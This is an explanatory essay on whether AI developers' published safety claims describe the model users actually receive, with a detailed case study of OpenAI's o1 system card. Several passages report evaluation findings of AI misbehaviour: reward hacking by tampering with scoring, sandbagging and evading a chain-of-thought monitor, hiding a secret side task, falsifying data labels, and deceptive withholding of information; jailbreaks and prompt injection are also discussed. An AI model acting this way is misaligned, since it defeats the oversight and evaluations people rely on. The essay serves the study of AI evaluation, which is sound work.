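# Do published safety claims describe the AI model that users actually get?

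## What exactly does a published safety claim describe?

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually publish a safety document when they launch a major new model. Most call it a system card, and some call it a model card. It describes the safety tests that the company and its outside partners ran, the company's ratings of the most serious risks, and the protections around the model. When the company later changes the model or adds a variant, it may publish an addendum. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, covers a variant named GPT-6.1 Terra.

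A safety test has to run on a specific version of a model. A model's core is its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training, and a saved copy of them is called a checkpoint, or snapshot. The developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text, then uses post-training to shape behaviour such as tone and readiness to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training in two steps. The developer tunes the base model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write its own answers, rates them, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Each round of post-training produces new checkpoints.

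Users interact with a checkpoint as part of a deployed system, which includes everything that determines an answer: the weights, the settings used to run them, the instructions placed before the user's message, the tools, the safeguards and the software that runs it all. A published figure comes from one configuration of these parts. It applies to a user to the extent that their configuration matches the tested one in the parts that the claim depends on.

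### From message to answer

Suppose somebody types, "I'm locked out of my old laptop. How do I get in without the password?" Most people who ask this own the laptop, but a few do not.

The message reaches the model through a surface: the developer's consumer app, its API (the channel through which other companies' software sends requests), a cloud partner, or a third-party host. Software there matches the model's name to a checkpoint. A dated version name should always return the same checkpoint, while an alias returns whichever one the developer currently assigns to it. If the assignment changes, users may notice drift, a measurable change in the behaviour of a service that keeps its name. Safety documents can also be ambiguous about versions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied a model OpenAI released that September, says that its comparison figures for older models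 "may reflect later versions of those models" and may differ from the figures published at launch.

A service may also route different messages to different models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built Claude Fable 5 so that when its classifiers (small programs that sort text by content) detect a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. The classifiers might or might not flag the laptop question, and a test that bypassed the routing would measure a model that some users never reach when they ask about cybersecurity.

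The service then places a system prompt before the user's message. The developer writes this prompt for the app, while API customers write their own or leave it out. Testers also choose whether to include one. BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, stayed within its permitted bounds 99.93% of the time in one test "without deployment safety prompts", so the figure applies to the model without those prompts.

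A setting called reasoning effort controls how much computation the model uses to think before it answers, and it may be set higher or lower than in the test. The model may also work inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. With web search, it could look up the exact laptop and its known weaknesses, which a test of the model without a scaffold would miss.

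Safeguards operate outside the model and are separate from the refusals it learns in post-training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a fast classifier that picks out messages on sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model that judges them and can block the answer. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to users it has assessed as higher-risk, so two people can send identical words and get different replies. Some of its monitoring also varies with the product interface.

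Serving software runs the model's weights on the developer's or a hosting company's machines. To save money, the operator may quantize the model, which means storing the weights or computing with them at lower numerical precision. This can change the model's outputs even though the checkpoint keeps its name, and the testers may have used the full-precision version.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

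OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the Astra card, lists three different kinds of statement together. It says that GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws with the right tools and access. It also reports that the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and that OpenAI monitors the model's tool use for misbehaviour. These statements describe, in order, what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what the surrounding system is there to catch, so evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

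A capability claim depends on the weights, the reasoning effort and the scaffold. It should not depend on refusals, because a determined attacker will try to get round them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, therefore calls for testing at the highest settings, with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this policy as the foundation of its approach.

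Refusals can make a model seem much less capable than it is. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%. The warning threshold, based on expert performance, was 80%, so the raw score fell below it and the adjusted score above it. The adjusted score is an upper bound, because the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong. Tests can also miss abilities that better prompting or more time might reveal, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. Most mismatches between what was tested and what users get make a capability claim too reassuring. The exception is when a developer tests a stronger checkpoint than the one it releases.

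Tendencies, such as the refusal rate or sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily), depend mainly on post-training and the system prompt. Anthropic assessed tendency and capability separately when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign. A "helpful-only" version, with the training to refuse harmful requests reduced or removed, fell well short of being able to run one on its own. The fully trained version refused the tasks, so Anthropic would have learned little about the model's capability by testing that version alone.

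The choice of test questions also affects what a safety claim describes. OpenAI builds its main refusal benchmark from conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Someone who reads those rates as the odds of a bad answer in ordinary use will overestimate the risk, even if the tested and deployed systems are identical.

A claim about safeguards applies only where those safeguards are switched on, which can depend on the product, the user and the topic. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi describes two Anthropic products that share an underlying model but have different safeguards, with Mythos's being more permissive, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's evidence about Fable's classifiers in those fields therefore does not carry over to Mythos.

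Refusals and safeguards combine by multiplication:

*share of harmful requests that succeed = share the model answers × share of those answers that the safeguards miss*

If the model answers 3% of harmful requests and the safeguards miss a tenth of those answers, 0.3% succeed. The safeguards' miss rate has to be measured on requests that have already got past the model. A disguised request may get past both the model and the classifier, and then the miss rate on harmful requests in general will be far too low. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together.

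Developers often test models without system-level safeguards on purpose. OpenAI ran the refusal benchmark this way, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent using tools to carry out tasks "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". Such results overstate the risk to the public, which is safer than understating it, but they may be about right for customers whose access to the model lacks those safeguards.

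One mismatch can push different claims in different directions:

| How the test differed from the service | Capability claim | Tendency claim | Safeguard claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, less capable checkpoint | Too reassuring | Either way | Either way |
| Lower reasoning effort or a weaker scaffold | Too reassuring | Either way | Either way |
| Helpful-only version instead of the released one | About right for a determined attacker | Too alarming | Too alarming, since refusals would stop some requests first |
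| Protective system prompt that the user lacks | Little effect | Too reassuring | Little effect |
| Classifiers off in the test, on in the service | Right for the model, too alarming for the public | Right for the model, too alarming for the public | Not measured |
| Classifiers on in the test, off in the service | Too reassuring: a blocked answer can look like inability | Too reassuring | Too reassuring |

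More reasoning effort could make a model either harder or easier to supervise. It generally makes a model more capable, which might help it avoid detection. But when OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to carry out a forbidden side task in secret, the model was better at hiding the task from a monitor of its written reasoning at low effort. At high effort, it wrote more and sometimes inadvertently revealed the task.

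### One refusal figure, two products

Heron is an invented model that its developer offers through an app and an API. The developer writes 1,000 harmful requests, 200 of them about self-harm, and tests Heron on them with the app's system prompt in place. Heron refuses 970. The developer publishes a one-line claim that Heron refuses 97% of harmful requests.

This is correct for the app. The app's system prompt contains a paragraph on how to respond to people in distress, and Heron's handling of self-harm depends heavily on that paragraph. A tutoring company that uses the API writes its own prompt, about algebra and essay structure. With that prompt, Heron still refuses 776 of the 800 requests on other subjects, but only 104 of the 200 about self-harm.

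| | Self-harm (200) | Other subjects (800) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| App, with the developer's prompt | 194 refused (97%) | 776 refused (97%) | 970 refused (97%) |
| API, with the tutoring company's prompt | 104 refused (52%) | 776 refused (97%) | 880 refused (88%) |

Harmful answers have risen from 30 to 120, though the model's weights and name are the same. The published figure was accurate, but only under a condition that the developer left out and the tutoring company had no way to guess. Even a corrected overall figure of 88% would not give that company enough information, because the 52% figure applies to its students. If the developer had tested without its own prompt and published 88%, the app would have looked worse than it is.

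### When an old result still counts

Developers cannot repeat every test after every change, and they don't need to. A result for one configuration can be good evidence about another if the developer shows that the change is small and of a known kind, and that a partial retest covered its likely effects.

Whether a change is small has to be judged by its effect on the system's behaviour. In the Heron example, the developer changed none of the weights, yet the refusal rate on self-harm requests fell by 45 percentage points. A long round of extra training on Norwegian grammar might change many weights and do much less harm. The natural way to measure a change is to compare the old and new systems on the same broad set of requests.

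A change is of a known kind when the developer can name the altered part and trace which claims depend on it. A capability result should still hold under a new system prompt, provided the testers had bypassed the model's refusals. New weights affect more claims, including those about safeguards that haven't changed. For example, some of OpenAI's classifiers read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model. An old classifier's record is therefore weak evidence of how well it will perform on a new checkpoint.

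The retest should then focus on subjects where damage is likely. Fifty self-harm requests under the tutoring company's prompt would have produced about 24 harmful answers, compared with the one or two expected from the published figure. Fifty requests on other subjects would have shown nothing wrong. The number of requests also matters. If 50 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes around 300 requests without a failure.

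Repeating old tests can also miss new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of its refusals. OpenAI tried previously known jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards and found no material regressions. It then searched for new techniques, found more that worked, and had to add mitigations. Stability in one tendency also doesn't guarantee stability in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that two newer models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits) but were less resistant to jailbreaks.

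A finding that a model is dangerous can be applied to its successor with less new evidence than a finding that it is safe. If a developer already treats a model as dangerous and keeps strong safeguards on its successor, an outdated capability result does little harm, because the worst outcome is excess caution. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs fresh support whenever the model might have gained it. OpenAI's framework requires fairly little in this harder case. If a model fell below the "High" risk threshold, versions that OpenAI makes by distilling it (training another model on its outputs), fine-tuning it or quantizing it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. That presumption seems sensible for quantization, since lower precision is unlikely to add abilities, but weaker for fine-tuning,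 which can teach a model new things. It doesn't establish in either case whether the new version still refuses what the old one refused.

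## Was the o1 in OpenAI's system card the o1 that users received?

The system card only partly describes the o1 that users received. OpenAI launched o1, a reasoning model, in ChatGPT on 5 December 2024. The company later said it had run its refusal and jailbreak tests on the version it launched, but had tested for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint. Outside red teamers, experts who look for ways to make a model misbehave, had also worked with earlier versions. Readers could not work out most of this on launch day. OpenAI explained it two weeks later, and by then it had released a newer o1 that the card doesn't cover.

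### From o1-preview to o1

OpenAI trains its o1 models to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before they answer. It first released o1-preview, an early version, and o1-mini, a faster one. OpenAI (2024) described both in a document dated 12 September 2024 and titled *OpenAI o1 System Card*, although it did not release the full o1 for another three months.

The tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, at the time a 2023 draft, mattered most for release. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It could release a model only if the version with safety training rated medium or below. Both September models rated medium for persuasion and CBRN, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

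OpenAI ran these tests on a "near-final" o1-preview and then noted where the final model did better. The clearest case was capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. The near-final model solved 26.7% of the high-school-level puzzles and 2.5% of the professional-level ones, while the final model solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Readers of the September card could therefore see how much the two checkpoints differed on this test.

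For the full o1, they got less. OpenAI (2024) published that card on 5 December, under the same title and with the same four ratings. It again described the model in the Preparedness tests as near-final, but this time it gave no results for the final one. On several tests, o1 did no better than o1-preview:

| Test | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
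| Hacking puzzles, college level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking puzzles, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems) | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions in which the model earned at least a bronze medal, given ten attempts) | 37% | 24% |

The o1-preview puzzle scores are higher than they were in September because OpenAI had updated its method. OpenAI attributed o1's lower puzzle scores largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

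In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the public exchange that followed. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, asked what OpenAI had done to make o1 worse, and suspected that it had quantized the model too heavily or cut its thinking time. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied that OpenAI had not run some benchmarks on the release version, and that the Preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon wasn't sure why the company had not communicated this better. When somebody asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card, the answer was that progress was too rapid, and that the Preparedness tests were meant more to certify that a model is not dangerous than to showcase its abilities.

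That answer correctly describes the purpose of the tests, but it makes the choice of checkpoint harder to defend, because such tests understate the risk when run on a weaker checkpoint.

The comparison that puzzled Patel was also uneven, because it measured a finished o1-preview against an unfinished o1. In a note in the persuasion chapter, OpenAI wrote that the card's o1-preview results no longer came from the near-final version but from the final one that users had.

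### The critique and the correction

thezvi had already drafted a long reading of the card when he realised that much of its data did not describe the released model. He accused OpenAI of failing to test what it shipped and of failing to tell readers so, and he made the same complaint about o1 pro, a separate variant. On the morning of 11 December he asked OpenAI which results applied to the released models. By the afternoon of 13 December he had received no substantive answer.

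On 17 December OpenAI released another version of o1, o1-2024-12-17. According to OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024), it was a newly post-trained version of the model in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT would switch to it "soon". It was also the first full o1 that OpenAI offered to API developers, so they started with a different version from the one OpenAI had launched.

Two days later, OpenAI added a section called "Scope of testing" to the web version of the card. In it, OpenAI (2024) names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release, and, for most of the tests, says which one was tested. One footnote dates the section to 19 December. In another, OpenAI says the card does not cover the 17 December model or any later update.

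| Tests | What OpenAI wrote on 5 December | What OpenAI wrote by 19 December |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, false statements, bias | No version named | o1-dec5-release |
| Multilingual ability | No version named | o1-dec5-release |
| Safety of the chain of thought | o1-preview in the descriptions of the tests | o1-dec5-release, with the old descriptions still in place |
| External red teaming | "Various snapshots" | o1-near-final-checkpoint, with the old wording still in place |
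| Preparedness tests | A near-final model | o1-near-final-checkpoint |

This corrects part of the critique, because thezvi had assumed that the refusal and jailbreak results also came from the old checkpoint. The assumption was understandable, since the original PDF listed no version for those results. Roon's replies, which mentioned only the Preparedness results and one machine-learning benchmark, fit OpenAI's later account better. thezvi also presumed that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for autonomous abilities, had the final o1. He could have known otherwise, because OpenAI had written on 5 December that METR evaluated "an earlier checkpoint".

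The correction doesn't make o1 look better, though. thezvi had blamed the old checkpoint for the lack of improvement in refusals, but if OpenAI ran those tests on the launch version, the scores describe the model that people used. On the harder of OpenAI's two main refusal benchmarks, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 93.4% for o1-preview. On requests about non-violent crime, the rate fell from 96.1% for o1-preview to 86.6% for o1. Some of that drop may be noise, but users can no longer assume that a better checkpoint had fixed it.

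OpenAI now says that all the external red teaming was done on the near-final checkpoint, but elsewhere in the card it still says that red teamers used various snapshots between October and early December. The appendix uses a third name, "o1-redteam", for the model in transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI reports that red teamers rated o1 safer than its older model GPT-4o in about 60% of comparisons, but outsiders can't be sure which version of o1 they were rating.

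OpenAI also left one group of tests out of its list. These tests measured whether o1 puts OpenAI's instructions above those of a company that builds on the API, and the company's above the user's. They matter most to API customers, who received the 17 December version. That version came later than both of the checkpoints OpenAI could have used for these tests.

### Other changes to the web version

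OpenAI also changed at least one safety score between the PDF and web versions. StrongReject is an academic jailbreak benchmark, and OpenAI reports how safe each model remains against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the PDF, o1-preview scores 0.84 and o1 scores 0.72, a drop that thezvi called "substantial backsliding". In the web version, o1-preview scores 0.66 and o1 still scores 0.72, so o1 appears safer than o1-preview. No footnote explains the new figure. OpenAI may have corrected a typo or rerun the test.

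The web page's dates are also inconsistent. The top of the page still reads "Updated: December 5, 2024", although OpenAI added a section on 19 December. The reference list gives an access date of 21 December for a paper on deliberative alignment, a method of training models to reason about safety rules. OpenAI also rewrote its passage on safeguards to describe this method. It therefore seems to have edited the page at least once after the 19 December addition, which is the only edit it dated.

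### A deception rate that may belong to o1-preview

OpenAI looked for deception by having GPT-4o read the model's chains of thought and answers and flag cases where the model knowingly gave false information or left out something crucial. In both versions of the December card, OpenAI reports that GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses", but it describes the sample as o1-preview's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts. OpenAI had also checked GPT-4o's accuracy as a monitor, 92%, only on o1-preview's outputs.

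In the September card, OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged 811 of 102,443 chains of thought from o1-preview, or 0.79%. In the December card, the total was exactly the same, but the number of flags was 180.

OpenAI may have run the same prompts on o1 and forgotten to update the description. That would explain the identical total and the new category of flagged answers, in which the model invents a policy and withholds information because of it. These account for 91 of the 180 flags. If the answers did come from o1, it was deceptive less than a quarter as often as o1-preview. Alternatively, OpenAI may have re-examined o1-preview's old answers with a revised monitor or stricter criteria, in which case the fall would not be evidence about o1. The example conversations don't show which happened, because OpenAI labels them "o1" in both cards, even though those in the September card came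 from o1-preview.

The "Scope of testing" section favours the first reading, since OpenAI says there that it ran the chain-of-thought tests on o1-dec5-release. That reading can't hold for the whole chapter, though, because OpenAI says it reused its o1-preview tests for the summaries of reasoning that ChatGPT shows to users, as the same model was still writing them. Until OpenAI clarifies which model produced the 0.17% figure, it can't safely be quoted as o1's deception rate.

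### Which o1 did the US and UK institutes test?

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that evaluate new models, also tested o1 before its launch. They published their findings on 18 December in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* but did not identify the checkpoint. In the full technical report, they first describe the model as "a version of OpenAI's o1 model" and then call it "o1" throughout (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

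This version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so US AISI and UK AISI adjusted their prompts and software to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better optimised for tool use might score higher on many tests, and they made no claims about other versions. The faults resemble those that OpenAI says it reduced after the near-final checkpoint, so the institutes may well have had that checkpoint or an earlier one, but this is a guess based on the faults.

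Their warning matters because some of the scores were low. The UK institute found that o1 solved 36% of hacking tasks at "apprentice" level, while the best of the older models it used for comparison solved 46%. On software engineering tasks, o1 solved 50% and the best older model 67%. Somebody who took these as scores for the o1 in ChatGPT might conclude that it was worse than older models. o1 did better in the US institute's tests. It solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved, while the best older model solved 35%.

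### Did the earlier results still apply?

OpenAI judged that its earlier results on severe risks still applied to o1 after the changes that followed the near-final checkpoint. Its reasons, given in "Scope of testing", are that the changes were "incremental post-training improvements" in how well o1 followed formats and instructions, and that the base model remained the same. It gives no scores from before and after the changes.

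An unchanged base model is weak evidence that two versions of a model will perform alike on safety tests. o1-preview presumably kept its base model between the near-final and final versions in September, yet its success rate on the high-school hacking puzzles rose by 16 percentage points.

The changes that OpenAI names should also affect the results. In the hacking tests, a model can use tools for up to 60 rounds per attempt, and a good idea can fail because the model formats a command wrongly. OpenAI blamed weaker instruction-following for most of o1's shortfall against o1-preview. METR judged that about 70% of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious, including failures to use tools correctly. Better instruction-following should raise such scores, as Roon had said.

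The 17 December version offers a rough check. VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens its most powerful model o1 up to third party developers* (2024) gives its score on SWE-bench Verified as 48.9%, 8 points above the near-final checkpoint. Both the article and the card give o1-preview's score as 41.3%, which suggests that OpenAI used a similar method each time, though a better scaffold for the new version could account for some of the gain. The card has no score for the version launched in ChatGPT on 5 December, so it's also unclear how much of the gain users already had then.

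When OpenAI released the 17 December version, it said that this version maintained the frontier capabilities evaluated in the card. OpenAI thus used the card to vouch for a model that it excluded from the card two days later.

The argument is much stronger for the decision to release o1. The launch version would have had to rate high in at least one area to block the release. In cybersecurity and autonomy, it would have had to rise two levels, from low to high, which better formatting seems unlikely to cause.

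CBRN was only one level away, but the evidence there is more reassuring. Outside experts used a version of o1 without the additional safety training to work through 34 scenarios for designing new chemical and biological weapons. They rated 22 scenarios medium, 12 low and none high. Many of the other biology tests were question-and-answer tests, where tool use matters less.

Persuasion was also one level away. People judged o1's arguments more persuasive than a randomly chosen human's about 80–90% of the time, but OpenAI counts only results above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. Even thezvi wrote that he would be surprised if o1 turned out to be high in any area, though not if it was medium in more areas than OpenAI had listed.

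The two low ratings, for cybersecurity and autonomy, are therefore in doubt. A mistake in either would not have stopped the release, but it could have affected the safeguards. OpenAI stepped up its monitoring for CBRN and persuasion because it had rated both medium, and it might have needed to do the same for cybersecurity if the launch version deserved a medium rating there. OpenAI could have largely settled the question by rerunning the hacking puzzles and autonomy tasks on o1-dec5-release and publishing the scores, as it had done with the puzzles for o1-preview in September.

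## How often is the tested checkpoint not the released one, and how much can that matter?

Developers regularly publish results from versions that users never received, but o1 was unusual because OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint. For later models, when OpenAI names the version tested, it has run most of these tests on the launched model. It has used early checkpoints mainly for outside testing and studies with human participants. Nobody can give an industry-wide rate because developers publish many results without naming the version.

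### Which version did the testers have?

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and fast reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, eight weeks after o1. This time the card included a "Scope of testing" section from the start (OpenAI, 2025). In it, OpenAI says it used a near-final checkpoint only for the external red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants. It ran everything else on the launched model, including the hacking and autonomy tests that remain in doubt for o1. It kept the results from the near-final checkpoint for the same reason as with o1.

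The remaining gap was narrower than o1's, but it affected o3-mini's persuasion rating. That rating was medium, one level below the rating that would have blocked the model's release. The evidence on persuasion from human participants describes a version that users didn't get.

Later cards vary in how much they disclose:

| Model | Versions tested | What the developer says about the difference |
|---|---|---|
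| o3-mini | Near-final checkpoint for external red teaming and two persuasion tests; launched model for the rest | Same base model, small post-training changes |
| Deep research (a ChatGPT feature) | For severe risks, the launched model and a research version without the final safety training | The research version helps to show the model's full abilities |
| o3 and o4-mini | Earlier checkpoints for METR; several near-final checkpoints for red teaming with images; early checkpoints and launch candidates for outside assessors generally | No comparison |
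| Claude Opus 4.6 | For dangerous capabilities, two partly trained snapshots, a helpful-only one and the final one | Staff checked large drops in score between checkpoints by hand |
| GPT-6 Astra | Near-final version for Apollo Research; pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints, plus two configurations with safeguards, for SecureBio | Apollo's version was "representative" |

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. Their system card pools the red teamers' ratings from several checkpoints of each model. If the last o3 checkpoint was safer than the first, the pooled rating describes neither of them. The red teamers generally judged both models safer than o1, but readers can't tell whether that held for the versions OpenAI launched.

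The GPT-6 Astra card has no equivalent of "Scope of testing". OpenAI describes the versions that some outside testers used, but for most of its own tests it refers only to "Astra", which may well mean the launched model. Readers also have to take the word "representative" on trust, because OpenAI gives no scores comparing Apollo's version with the released one.

Comparison figures can have the same problem, because OpenAI usually takes an older model's scores from the latest version of that model. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) reports that o1 got 55% of answers right on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, while the o3 card reports 47%. The difference might come from a newer version of o1 or from a change in the questions or grading. Either way, a changed baseline can account for part of a new model's apparent improvement over an older one.

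### Are the two versions "basically identical"?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that former OpenAI staff had criticised the company for testing earlier checkpoints. One called it bad practice for a company to release a model different from the one it had evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it launched.

OpenAI's own results give this reply mixed support. The jump in o1-preview's hacking scores between its near-final and final versions is a counterexample. On the other hand, OpenAI ran three new biology tests on two versions of Astra, and the choice of version made little difference. These tests are a proxy for the ability to design new biological threats, and OpenAI set a provisional warning threshold for each:

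| What the model had to predict | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter the cells of which mammals (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in evolving viruses and bacterial DNA (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

On each test, the gap between the two versions is much smaller than the distance from the better one to the threshold, so OpenAI would have reached the same conclusion with either. Other mismatches can be judged the same way, by comparing the likely change in score with the distance to the threshold. These two versions differ in their refusal training, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how much a model changes in its last weeks of development. In the summary table of its card, OpenAI cautiously reports whichever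 version came closer to the threshold. The helpful-only version did worse on the protein test, so a developer that relied on it alone would have slightly underestimated the model.

Tendencies can vary far more between versions. OpenAI built deep research, which searches the web in many steps and writes a report, on an early version of o3. On 55 handwritten requests that tested whether the model followed OpenAI's rules on personal data, the launched model scored 0.96 out of 1 and a "rails free" version scored 0.69. OpenAI also tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the model to find. Five kinds of text attack succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time on a version without the final safety training. On the launched model, four of them never succeeded and the fifth succeeded about 0.5% of the time.

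A near-final checkpoint should differ from the final one by much less than this, since it has usually had most of its safety training. But OpenAI substantially changed the behaviour of these deep research models through post-training, even though they all came from the same line of development, which is another reason not to rely on a shared base model.

Some properties also keep changing throughout training. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, which works less well if the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI measures this control by giving the model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra's control increased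 markedly during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Testing a checkpoint from early in that stage would have made Astra look easier to monitor than it is.

Weaknesses found in a tested checkpoint may carry over to the released model better than reassuring results do. OpenAI collected the hardest conversations from o3-mini's red teaming, which had used the near-final checkpoint, and later ran several models on them. o3-mini gave a safe answer only 24% of the time, compared with 62% for o1. A low score was expected, because OpenAI had chosen conversations in which o3-mini gave unsafe answers. OpenAI doesn't say which version of o3-mini scored 24%, but if it was the launched one, most of these attacks still worked after launch.

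### Three runs out of ten, then six

Testers may learn little about the difference between two checkpoints even when they run the same task on both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested o1 under an earlier name, uses a simulated 32-step network attack. In April 2026 it reported that a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May it reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint.

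The success rate seems to have doubled, but chance alone could easily produce such a result. Suppose the two checkpoints were equally capable. The 9 successes would then have fallen at random among the 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 runs out of 20, and in 62,120 of them the split between the checkpoints is at least as uneven as 3 against 6. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, divides the second number by the first:

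*p = 62,120 ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.37*

Two equally capable checkpoints would therefore produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 37% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%. Since the older checkpoint succeeded 3 times, the newer one would have needed 9 successes out of 10 to meet that standard.

Concluding that the checkpoints are equally capable would be just as wrong, because a 95% confidence interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. AISI would need 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. Even then, the statistics would account only for chance. A higher compute limit or a better scaffold in the second test could raise the score without any improvement in the model.

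The uncertainty matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, three independent attempts have a 66% chance of at least one success. If each has a 60% chance, that rises to 94%. Someone who used the April result to describe the newer checkpoint would correctly conclude that it can complete the attack, since a single success establishes that, but might be badly wrong about how reliably.

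### What early tests are good for

A developer could avoid the mismatch by running every test on the final checkpoint, but that would mean either a shorter test or a later launch. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, opened o3-mini's near-final checkpoint to public jailbreak attempts on 4 January 2025, 27 days before launch. METR's work on the earlier o3 and o4-mini checkpoints spanned 15 days.

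Apollo had access to a near-final version of Astra for only three days, and could see the model's chain of thought on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still didn't regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had little time and because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo might have learned more from a few extra weeks with a slightly older checkpoint.

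METR's findings on o3 raise a more basic objection to late testing. METR caught o3 reward hacking, or cheating to get a higher score, in about 1% of all task attempts. In 5 of 24 attempts to speed up a piece of software, for example, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring. METR saw no sign that the model was also sandbagging, or deliberately hiding its abilities, but might not have been able to tell from the outputs. OpenAI's summary of METR's report includes the warning that outsiders can give only limited assurances from tests on a fully trained model, and that testing during development may be important for stronger assurances.

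Testing earlier checkpoints can help detect sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought flagged fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. A model that did this unprompted could pass a final test of dangerous knowledge by hiding what it knows. A sharp drop from an earlier checkpoint's score would be a reason to investigate.

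Anthropic checked four snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests on those snapshots. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded them for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. According to thezvi, its staff also looked by hand at cases where scores had dropped a lot from earlier to later checkpoints.

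Testing throughout training can also expose faults in the tests. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model received five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell it that only one would. Some interim checkpoints of Astra inferred this from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single_true". The final model scored 0%, so OpenAI might have missed the leak if it had looked only at that score. It has retired the test, partly because of the leak.

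Developers also need to know how an early version behaves because they may already be using it. OpenAI's staff used Astra models as coding agents before the public launch, and the company now requires a model to pass alignment tests before it becomes broadly available internally. The early checkpoint is the right one to test when deciding whether to allow that internal use.

### What a partial retest adds

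OpenAI's procedure for o3-mini was a reasonable compromise. It did the slow testing that involved people on a near-final checkpoint and ran the automated tests on the launched one. Its weakness is that, by OpenAI's account, no published test was run on both, so readers can't compare scores to see how much the model changed in between.

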